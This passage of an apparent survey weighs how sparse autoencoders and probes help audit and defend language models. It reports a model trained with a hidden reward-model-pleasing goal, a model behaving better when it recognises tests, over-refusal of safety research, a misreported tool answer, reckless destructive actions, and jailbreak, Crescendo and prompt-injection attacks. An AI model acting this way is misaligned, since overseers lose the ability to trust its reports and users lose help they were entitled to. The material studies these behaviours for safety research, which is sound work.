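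The model also began to act on the held-back biases, such as a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Training had never directly rewarded such verses, but the model added one about 85% of the time when asked for a one-line poem. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models and applied it to any bias it had read about.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for this strategy inside the model with the same graph method they used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a CLT with 10 million features on pretraining text, which included the documents about the fictional study but no conversations. In that text, one feature was active almost only where a document mentioned the study or its biases. They then tested it on 100 short questions and statements. It was active on all of them with chat formatting, but on only one, a request for a poem, without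 the formatting. Five more features that seemed related to the biases were active on 19% to 100% of the formatted prompts and at most 3% of the unformatted ones.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had tied the biases to the model's role as an assistant, so that the concept was active in every conversation. Alternatively, because the CLT was trained on documents and not conversations, it may have represented chat formatting with a poorly fitting feature. Running the same test on the model before fine-tuning would show whether the link was new.

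The interventions give better evidence that the features matter. Inhibiting the bias features made the model much less likely to act on the biases:

| Behaviour | Directly trained? | Before | After inhibiting bias features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising the user to call 9-1-1, after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote, after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |

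The first row is the probability of continuing with the extra verse in one example, and the other two are shares of 50 sampled continuations. In the attribution graph for the law-school answer, the bias features and features for law together activated features for voting, for contacting the authorities and for phrases such as "by the way".

The chocolate bias worked differently. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Features for herbs and other recipe-related subjects contributed more, without any input from the bias features. Training had apparently created a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in addition to the general strategy. Inhibiting the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so their weak contribution was necessary. But a directly trained habit could also be strong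 enough to produce the answer without them, in which case an auditor looking for a goal would not find one.

Lindsey and colleagues knew the model's goal before they started, and their dictionary's training data included the documents describing it. An auditor who didn't know the goal would have to notice a few suspicious features among 10 million. Lindsey and colleagues suggest narrowing the search to the features that are active whenever the model acts as an assistant.

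Marks and colleagues also ran a blind exercise, in which teams audited the model without being told its goal. This is a better test of discovery, but it has to separate the contribution of the features from that of the training data. A team that can search the data might find the fictional study without examining any features.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

AI developers publish *system cards*, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include this kind of interpretability work. The work addressed a problem with the safety tests. The model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely did anything harmful in those cases. If it sometimes recognised a test without saying so, its good behaviour in tests might not carry over to real use.

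Anthropic trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On tests of misaligned behaviour, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among those whose activity had risen most. One test set consisted of artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. For this set, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have activated them.

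On the same scenarios, the ten features whose activity increased most included ones for cautious refusals, requests for harmful instructions and attempts to plant commands in the text that a model reads. A feature active on jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs became less active on such tests, which Anthropic takes as a sign of real improvement. Training therefore strengthened both the recognition of artificial scenarios and the tendency to refuse, so these comparisons alone cannot separate their effects.

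To test for an effect on behaviour, the researchers inhibited ten SAE features related to fiction, fakery or testing, one at a time. They did the same with four vectors computed without an SAE, by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts, such as descriptions of a test and of a conversation. Without any intervention, the model's outputs expressed suspicion in over 80% of the 100 artificial scenarios, and the model misbehaved in none.

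Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model voice suspicion less often. Inhibiting some of them also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios, though most directions gave rates of 1% to 5% or none at all. Inhibiting ten random features of the same size produced no misbehaviour, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without any intervention.

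The effect depended heavily on the test. Inhibition led to misbehaviour in one or a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none of the scenarios about financial crime. The researchers also chose the intervention strengths that gave the largest effect while keeping the model coherent. The 8% to 9% is therefore the highest result from many attempts, not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

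Anthropic also inhibited the features during longer conversations in which another model played the auditor. Inhibiting the feature for fake or suspicious content made several kinds of concerning behaviour more common, mostly complying with harmful instructions. In one scenario, the model managed a mine that was poisoning the water of nearby villages. The unaltered model called the scenario a test and declined to take part, while the model with the feature inhibited kept maximising production.

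This feature probably represents more than the recognition of tests. It is active on false statements and promotes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious", so inhibiting it could also make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing. The model would then comply with more harmful instructions even if it had never considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions may mix test recognition with representations of ethical behaviour, but considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to ethics. Inhibiting the feature in realistic cases of fraud that the model does not take for tests would help settle the question.

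The features also explained little of the variation in the model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version and excluded those that mentioned being tested. In the rest, the activity of four features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests accounts for part of the model's improvement over earlier models but not all of it, and says it does not yet understand the mechanism. None of the features that changed most during training concerned deception or secrecy. Anthropic calls these experiments "far from airtight", so this finding is only weak evidence that the model was not trying to fool its testers.

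Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes repeating the inhibition experiments using only vectors from contrasting prompts. One vector made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse, but misbehaviour stayed near zero in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. SAE features had helped to identify the problem in the earlier model, but the researchers could intervene on it without them.

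### Refusals and false reports in Claude Opus 4.6

#### Refusing safety research

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem with a set of reasonable research requests. The Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% of them, and Opus 4.6 refused 14%.

In one of the remaining refusals, a user asked for code to make test prompts more realistic, so that a model could not tell it was being evaluated. Opus 4.6 declined, saying in part that the code would undermine safety evaluations. The code was meant to improve them, so Anthropic wondered whether the model was giving a false excuse.

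Features for harmful requests and deceptive actions were active on the user's prompt. When the model gave its odd justification, the researchers found no features for concealment or false excuses beyond those already active on the prompt. They conclude that the model refused because it took the request to be harmful, which would make its stated reason mistaken but sincere.

This is a plausible reading, but Anthropic describes no intervention on the features, and the request was itself about deceiving a model. A deception feature could be active on any request about deception, including those the model helps with. Comparing refused requests with similar ones that the model answered would show whether the features distinguish the two. The missing concealment features are even weaker evidence, because an SAE trained on one layer may lack a feature for false excuses.

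#### Misreporting a tool's answer

In another test, a tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a mathematics problem, 492 instead of 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features for software bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was deceiving the user on purpose.

An attribution graph suggested a more innocent cause than deception. The model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem. When it reported the result, one path carried the ending "92" from the tool's output and another carried "91" from the earlier calculation, and the second determined its answer. The deception features shown in the card were active on the tokens after the false answer, so they could not have produced it.

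Anthropic infers that the model recognised its report as misleading after writing it. An *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe activations in words, also described the tokens after "491" as part of a deceptive response. These later activations may show only that the model detected a mismatch between two numbers in the text. Without the graph, the same features could have led the researchers to conclude that the model had planned to deceive. Anthropic says the evidence suggests the explanation drawn from the graph, but reports no intervention to test it.

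#### Answers that contradict the reasoning

During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out one answer and gave another. In one geometry problem, it repeatedly calculated an area of 24, wrote that it kept putting 48 instead, and finally answered 48, which training had mistakenly rewarded as the correct answer. An attribution graph traced the final answer to a feature for saying "48", which was active while the model was still processing the problem. Anthropic concludes that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

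The written steps therefore had little influence on the final answer. The conflict is visible in the text here, unlike in Claude 3.5 Haiku's cosine answer, where the invented steps looked consistent. The features help explain where the wrong number came from. Anthropic did not see such distressed reasoning in ordinary trial use and does not expect it to be common outside training.

According to the summary of its system card, Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. As in the tool case, a representation of transgression may accompany an action without causing it.

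### Features as explanations and as a means of discovery

In the three Opus 4.6 cases, features helped to explain behaviour that people or other tests had already found. The UK AI Security Institute reported the refusals, the false tool report came up in automated conversations, and the contradictory answers came up in a review of training data. Sonnet 4.5's outputs had also openly mentioned being tested, so the researchers already had a good idea of what to look for. Its features added evidence that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour even when its outputs didn't mention them.

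Features can also help find problems. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic monitored features for evaluation awareness, deception and distress on a fraction of its training transcripts, and used a Claude model to filter the flagged transcripts. Features for evaluation awareness were active for genuine reasons on about one in 1,000 transcripts. Researchers used these transcripts to identify several kinds of training task that made the model suspect it was being tested, including broken or impossible tasks. The model had usually stated this suspicion in its text as well, so a text search might have found most of the same transcripts.

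All these cases come from one developer that studied its own models and chose which examples to publish. Outsiders do not have the models' weights or the dictionaries, so they cannot check a label, try another SAE or look for cases where the same analysis failed. They could run similar audits on open models, for example with Gemma Scope 2, but this would not confirm the results for Claude. The published cases are good evidence that feature analysis can correct a wrong explanation of a model's behaviour, but they do not show how often it does.

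A clean result is even harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would be quite likely to miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing should reduce concern only a little. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit would find such a goal 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is

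$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 0.07 .$$

The risk has fallen only from 10% to about 7%. With a detection rate of 90%, it would have fallen to about 1%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for released models, and blind exercises on models with planted goals can estimate it only for similar goals.

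## Detecting harmful requests: features against simpler probes

The audits used features mostly to explain behaviour that someone had already noticed. A developer may also want to check every incoming request for harmful intent, and there is a simpler tool for that job. A linear probe is a classifier trained directly on a model's activations, using prompts that people have labelled. For an activation $x$ it computes a score, and it flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. SAE features offer an alternative input:

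$$s_{\text{dense}} = w \cdot x + b, \qquad s_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,f_i(x) + b.$$

A dense probe uses every number in the activation, while a sparse probe uses only the strengths $f_i(x)$ of a small set $S$ of SAE features.

The dense probe should fit its training prompts better because it can use more information, but it can also pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as punctuation. A probe limited to a few features for danger or violence has fewer ways to do this, so it might work better on unfamiliar prompts.

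### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing this prediction on the 9B chat version of Gemma 2. The probes classified requests by whether the user intended harm, regardless of how the model responded, so a request kept the label "harmful" even if a jailbreak succeeded.

The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also made harmless prompts that contained harmful text, for example by asking only how many words it had. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other sources and included harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. The test set also used two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks, such as repeating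 harmful text in capitals, that were not in the training prompts.

The dense probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set, although the best one came close to the dense probe on some unfamiliar tests. Probes with up to 50 features did nearly as well as the dense probe on familiar prompts, but their performance dropped more on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

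Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. On familiar prompts, it was only about 0.002 worse than a probe trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it was 0.048 worse. With a drop of that size, the probe wrongly ranks about 50 in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, instead of about one.

The team suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, since the training data for the original Gemma Scope did not include the chat model's own replies. Training new SAEs on conversations and fine-tuning the old ones helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, so a shortage of relevant text probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap, though the measurements were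 noisy.

Features were useful for one thing, which was finding a difference in formatting between the two training sets. A feature for question marks separated the sets very well because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers then removed such differences. This also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks, so the final comparison somewhat understates what the features contributed.

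### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research lower priority because of this test, other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and known defects of SAEs such as feature absorption. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, but they still expected SAEs to help with debugging puzzling behaviour. The same team released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

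The team disagreed about how much this one test shows, as one member said in a public exchange with Sam Marks, whose group had trained the model with a hidden goal. That member would have accepted a slightly worse sparse probe, but thought a large gap meant that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Either harmful intent is not a concept that the model uses, or the SAEs are bad at finding it.

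Marks replied that even a perfect dictionary might not have outperformed the simpler probes. He thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few human concepts, which is a claim about classifiers rather than SAEs. He would consider it fairer to let a person read the feature labels and exclude irrelevant features before training the probe.

His objection is persuasive for the probes with few features, but it doesn't apply to the probe on reconstructions, which could use the whole dictionary's output and still did worse. A perfect dictionary would reconstruct the original activation exactly, so the worse performance of that probe shows a defect in these particular SAEs.

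The test was also limited because the dense probe scored 0.999, so a sparse probe could at best tie it. Sparse features could show an advantage only on problems where dense probes perform less well.

### Scarce data, wrong labels and shifted text

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Two of the researchers, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on the DeepMind post, so the two studies are not fully independent. The team collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. They ran most experiments on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

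For each task, the SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. Its competitors were five standard classifiers trained on raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. Kantamneni and colleagues asked how much a researcher who already had these five would gain from adding SAE probes:

$$\text{gain} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of all methods}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best without SAEs}),$$

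where "best" means best on separate validation data. Suppose a dense probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.88 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The researcher would choose the SAE probe and lose 0.01. Picking the winner by its test score would hide such losses and make any additional method look useful.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made training harder:

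| Condition | What they varied | Average benefit from SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | None |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | None |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | None |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with translated or altered test text | None; often worse than logistic regression |

When labels are noisy or the data is shifted, validation scores predict test scores poorly, so these rows compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

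In one of the shifted tasks, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. A harm feature tied to English wording could miss a translated request in the same way.

#### Gains that disappeared

Several results favoured SAEs until the researchers improved the competing method. The clearest case concerns information spread over a whole prompt. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes using each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt slightly outperformed dense probes at detecting biology-related misuse. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the share on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

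But the dense probes still saw only the last token. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate over the prompt would not be a good remedy, since single coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning. The researchers instead trained a probe that learns which tokens to weigh:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{u} e^{x_u \cdot q}}.$$

The learned vector $q$ sets the weight of each token $t$, and $v$ sets what the probe detects there. When this probe was included in the comparison, the SAE probe's share of wins fell to 8.7%.

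Simpler probes also helped find faults in datasets that features had exposed. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled for grammar, a feature for ungrammatical text led researchers to many wrong labels, but ordinary logistic regression flagged many of the same sentences. In a set of human and AI-written texts, a punctuation feature revealed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and a dense probe applied to a large body of other text pointed to the same difference.

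Kantamneni and Engels write in a post about the paper that features were still considerably easier to use for this work, because sites like Neuronpedia already provide labels and examples. They also expect the dense method to miss an accidental cue that is only the second or third most important, because a dense probe yields only one direction, while a sparse probe yields several. This advantage is plausible, but they did not test it.

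### Detecting harm and predicting refusal

Yeo and colleagues reported a result that seems to contradict all this. Using plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests from WildJailbreak, they trained one probe on the few refusal features that their search had found in every category of harm, and another on raw activations. On a test set that included disguised harmful requests, the refusal-feature probe averaged 0.86 in Gemma 2 2B, against 0.68 for the raw-activation probe. In Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.75 and 0.51.

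The definition of a correct answer explains this. Yeo and colleagues tested only disguised requests that had gotten the model to comply, and counted a probe as correct if it classified them as harmless. They wanted to know whether a probe could detect the model's tendency to refuse, which is weak when a jailbreak works. Smith and colleagues would have marked the same answer wrong, because the user still intended harm.

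If the scores are the proportions of prompts a probe got right, rescoring the test by intent is easy. Llama's dense probe called only 3% of the disguised requests harmless, so it called the other 97% harmful.

| Model and probe | Plain requests called harmful | Disguised requests called harmless | Average as published | Average if both should be called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, dense | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
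| Gemma, refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Llama, dense | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Llama, refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

By this standard the dense probe does better in both models, and by a wide margin in Llama. Yeo and colleagues say that it overfitted to the harmful label. The Llama probe could equally have learned to detect harm even in disguised requests.

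Gemma's dense probe was less impressive, classifying about half the disguised requests as harmless. Its score is far below the near-perfect ones in DeepMind's test, but the tasks differed. In DeepMind's test, Smith and colleagues trained their probe on several jailbreaks that left the harmful words in place. Yeo and colleagues trained theirs only on plain requests, then tested it on disguised requests that had been reworded. They also used Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model than the 9B version in DeepMind's test.

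The refusal-feature probe may also predict refusal less well than its score suggests. The test left out disguised requests that the model had refused, so a probe that called every disguised request harmless would have scored perfectly on those that remained without tracking refusal. This probably doesn't fully explain the score, because Yeo and colleagues also found that refusal features lost much less activity when a jailbreak failed than when it succeeded. A proper test would still include the disguised requests that the model refused.

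The dense probe was also at a disadvantage. Harm and refusal mostly occurred together in its training data, so it could have learned to detect either one, while the sparse probe could use only features that a separate search had already linked to refusal. A dense probe trained on whether the model refused would be a fairer comparison, as would a simple measurement of the activation along the refusal direction.

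A monitor that predicts refusal would miss successful jailbreaks, which are the cases a developer most needs to catch. A monitor for harmful intent would flag them, along with requests the model would refuse anyway. Together, the two could identify prompts that are flagged as harmful but that the model is unlikely to refuse.

### Detection with newer models and suites

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared dense and sparse probes on a much more varied collection of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained each probe on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the remaining one.

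Detection is much harder on unfamiliar datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, the dense probe's AUROC was 0.996 on familiar datasets but 0.912 on unfamiliar ones, where the SAE probe's was 0.838. The SAE probe was still more accurate than the dense probe on nine of the 17 datasets (Fomin had merged two), including AdvBench's harmful requests and WildJailbreak. Nearly three quarters of its deficit in overall accuracy came from one large dataset of prompt injections, where its accuracy was 26% and the dense probe's was 63%.

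The order was reversed in Gemma 3 27B with an SAE from Gemma Scope 2, where the SAE probe was right on 76.2% of prompts and the dense probe on 68.3%. This is the best evidence so far that a newer suite might change the order, but accuracy depends on the threshold. Fomin also reports that the dense probe's AUROC at its best layer in Gemma was 0.920, slightly higher than in Llama, where its accuracy was 81.8%. The dense probe in Gemma may therefore have ranked prompts well but had a badly placed threshold, in which case recalibrating it could remove the SAE probe's lead.

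Fomin's results also count against the original reason for expecting sparse probes to generalise. A classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using SAE features, compared with 89.1% using raw activations. Sparse features can evidently represent accidental cues at least as clearly as meaningful ones. To find the features that depend on such cues, Fomin removed each dataset $i$ in turn and checked how much of a feature's weight survived:

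$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.5 when one dataset is missing, $r_j$ is 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama and 44% in Gemma were shortcuts of this kind. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off. Removing the shortcuts barely changed performance, because other features compensated.

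*Qwen-Scope* shows that a simple classifier can work when a text's wording reveals the concept. The Qwen team chose up to ten features at a layer that were active more often on toxic than on clean text, then flagged any text that activated at least one of them. In English, the best layers had an F1 score above 0.90, a measure that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of toxic texts caught. Features chosen in English also worked in many other languages, especially in the larger of the two models. However, this score does not show how a dense probe would do on the same examples. Toxic language also differs from harmful intent, which a user can express politely.

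Dense probes also have serious weaknesses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a probe for harmful requests trained on a base model kept similar accuracy on two later versions of the model. However, on an independent set of prompts, such probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also did not carry over to another. DeepMind's score of 0.999 is therefore not a good guide to how a dense probe would perform on real traffic.

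A classifier that reads only the text can also beat a dense probe at detecting direct harmful requests. In Fomin's comparison, LlamaGuard, a model trained to recognise unsafe conversations, caught 97.4% of these requests, while the dense probe caught 64.7% at a similar rate of false alarms. The dense probe did better on jailbreaks, catching 59.5% compared with LlamaGuard's 28.9%.

### Discovering unknown concepts

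Some defenders of SAEs accept most of these results but think detection is the wrong test. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified in advance. In a detection task, the researcher already has a concept, such as harmful intent, and can collect labelled examples of it. An SAE's reconstruction contains no more information than the original activation, so there is little reason to expect features to outperform a probe trained on the activation itself. Discovery starts with a question, such as why a model behaves oddly on some prompts, and the researcher needs a list of possible answers.

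They also argue that unreliable features do less damage in discovery than in detection. If a feature misses half the texts about a subject, a detector built on it misses those texts too. A researcher who only wants an idea can read the feature's label, mark the subject in the data by another method, and check whether it matters. This catches false leads, but if the dictionary has no feature for a concept, the researcher never gets the idea.

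Their main evidence comes from an earlier study by Movva and others, who examined what makes news headlines attract readers and how the parties' speeches in Congress differ. They trained SAEs on numerical representations of the texts, chose the features that best predicted the outcome, and turned those features' labels into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. This comparison favours SAEs over simpler methods, but it concerns patterns in text rather than the computation inside a model.

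As an example of a discovery about a model's internals, Peng and colleagues cite the attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues, in which features for possible rhymes suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a line of verse in advance. Interventions then confirmed it. This is a real discovery, but nobody tested whether a simpler method would have found it. Marks notes that in his group's auditing exercise, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. The benefit of using features for discovery therefore also depends on the method they are compared with.

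Marks attributes only about a third of interpretability's expected value to discovering unforeseen problems. He places more weight on cases where the researcher knows the concept but has no data that isolates it. His example is a classifier of biographies that learned to rely on gender because gender always went together with the correct answer in its training data. A person could identify the gender features from their labels and switch them off, without any examples that separated gender from the answer. Even in this case, deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well.

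## Strengthening refusal by amplifying features

A probe can flag a harmful request, but it does not change the model's answer. Several groups have therefore tried to use SAEs as a defence, most often by amplifying refusal-promoting features during inference. Their results also help show how separable refusal is from other behaviour. If a feature represented only the refusal of harmful requests, amplifying it would not affect responses to harmless requests or performance on general knowledge and arithmetic. When He and colleagues amplified a refusal feature in Qwen3, refusals of safe prompts rose by more percentage points than refusals of unsafe ones.

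### One refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

He and colleagues took their method of choosing a feature from *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024). That paper used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, and an SAE with 24,576 features at the model's sixth layer. The researchers recorded which features were active while the model refused a single request for instructions to make a weapon, and found 52 that were active on at least two tokens. They then clamped each of these to a high value, one at a time, and tested the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many disguised requests.

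A feature's activity during the refusal did not reliably predict its effect. Only eight of the 52 features raised refusals of unsafe prompts by more than five percentage points, and most of the others left the rate about the same or lowered it. O'Brien and colleagues used the strongest feature for their main experiments, at clamp values of 10 and 12. The table shows results on the full benchmarks, in percent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

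| Intervention | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Difference | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Main feature at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 50.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Main feature at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 27.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Runner-up feature at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 76.9 |
| Both features at 12 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 8.5 | 26.0 | 8.3 |
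| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 51.4 | 68.0 | 83.5 |

At the stronger setting, the model refused almost every unsafe prompt, but it also refused about two thirds of the safe ones. Its accuracy in school mathematics fell by more than half. With both features clamped, its MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The difference between the refusal rates on unsafe and safe prompts roughly measures how well the model separates the two. The main feature nearly halved this difference at the stronger setting, so most of the added refusals were indiscriminate. The runner-up feature increased the difference and reduced accuracy less. O'Brien and colleagues used the more aggressive feature for their main results, so those results make amplification look more harmful than it had to be.

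They also tested Crescendo, an attack in which a second model starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. Across five subjects, the average success rate fell from 56% to 33% at the stronger setting. A system prompt telling the model to be responsible and resist repeated requests brought the rate down to 29% with almost no loss of accuracy.

That last figure is unreliable. The paper's appendix reports that Crescendo succeeded 71% of the time with what appears to be the same system prompt, which had identical refusal rates on unsafe prompts. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. The discrepancy is larger than the improvement from amplifying the feature, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the feature or the prompt gave better protection in long conversations.

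### Entangled abilities or a crude intervention

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be "more deeply entangled with general language model capabilities than previously understood". They found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the accuracy benchmarks, so refusals did not cause its lower scores. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including on harmless subjects such as mathematics, and the model chose option C far more often than it should have. Passing activations through the SAE without amplifying any features lowered accuracy by only about two points on MMLU and not at all on GSM8K, so the SAE alone does not explain the drop.

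O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature that makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy, and accuracy fell by as much or more. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They therefore write that the losses seem to come from feature steering in general, not from a conflict between safety and ability.

The results at different strengths support this second reading. In Llama 3.1 8B, a moderate setting of one refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 60% to 73% and refusals of safe ones from 3% to 7%. MMLU accuracy fell by about two points, and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. At a higher setting, refusals of unsafe prompts reached 80% and GSM8K accuracy fell to 61%. At the next setting, refusals rose by only two more points, while GSM8K accuracy fell to 7%. If refusing and calculating depended on the same mechanism, we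 would expect them to change together. It seems more likely that the last increase pushed the activation outside the range that later layers can process.

Clamping is also crude because it gives the feature the same strength on every token. O'Brien and colleagues tried multiplying the feature's existing value instead, so that the intervention would be strongest where the feature was already present. MMLU accuracy still dropped sharply once the factor exceeded 500, which they take as a sign that the feature is present in ordinary questions. But a factor that large can turn a value of 0.02 into 10, and they applied it to values from before the SAE discards weak features, so the feature may normally play no part in answering those questions.

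The choice of layer is another possible weakness. O'Brien and colleagues trained SAEs at every sixth layer and used the one with the lowest training loss, but an early layer may be easy to reconstruct and still lack a clean representation of refusal. Assogba and colleagues later compared 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at the same layer and found that neither sparsity nor reconstruction quality reliably predicted how well steering would work.

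O'Brien and colleagues reduced the side effects by amplifying the feature only when a classifier had flagged the prompt as unsafe. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose by 28 points instead of 38, but accuracy and the handling of safe prompts suffered much less. The classifier accounts for most of this improvement, though. A developer who trusts the classifier could decline the flagged prompts without steering, and steering has no effect on the harmful prompts that the classifier misses.

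### Choosing features by comparing prompts

Other researchers have looked for better ways to choose features. Arad and colleagues (2025) proposed selecting them by their effect on the model's output, and Bhargav and Zhu (2025) proposed selecting them by contrasting prompts. O'Brien and colleagues' screening illustrates why it is useful to measure a feature's effects.

In Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), Assogba and colleagues measure every feature only on the words of a harmful request, once in the plain request and once in the same request inside a jailbreak. This works only with wrapper attacks, which add text around the request without rewording it. They discard features that differ in more than 95% of the pairs, because such differences probably reflect the prompt's format. They then use a statistical test to remove features that do not shift consistently in one direction,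 and rank the rest by their median shift divided by its standard deviation.

During use, CC-Delta moves the selected features $S$ back towards their values on the plain requests:

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \text{average of}\,\left(z_i^{\text{plain}} - z_i^{\text{jailbreak}}\right),$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's average strength on the words of the request, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the intervention. If a feature averages 3 on plain requests and 1 in jailbreaks, its shift is 2, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ the method adds three times its direction at each token.

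The sum does not depend on the prompt, so it is a single fixed vector. Assogba and colleagues point out that one can compute this vector in advance and run the model without the SAE. CC-Delta and ordinary dense steering therefore do the same thing at run time, but they differ in how they choose the vector.

#### What the defence achieved

Assogba and colleagues tested chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used 2,020 pairs of prompts covering five wrapper attacks to choose features, then tested the models on new requests with those five attacks and seven others, six of which rewrite the request. They also tested a thirteenth attack, PAIR, which revises its prompts in response to the model's answers.

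Safety scores run from 0 to 100 and are based on two automatic graders that rate how harmful the answers are. MMLU, the instruction-following test IFEval, and a fluency measure track any loss in general performance. The table compares safety scores on the twelve fixed attacks. For the two steering methods, it gives the best score reached without any of the three performance measures dropping by more than ten points.

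| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Dense steering | Reminder prompt | Input filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
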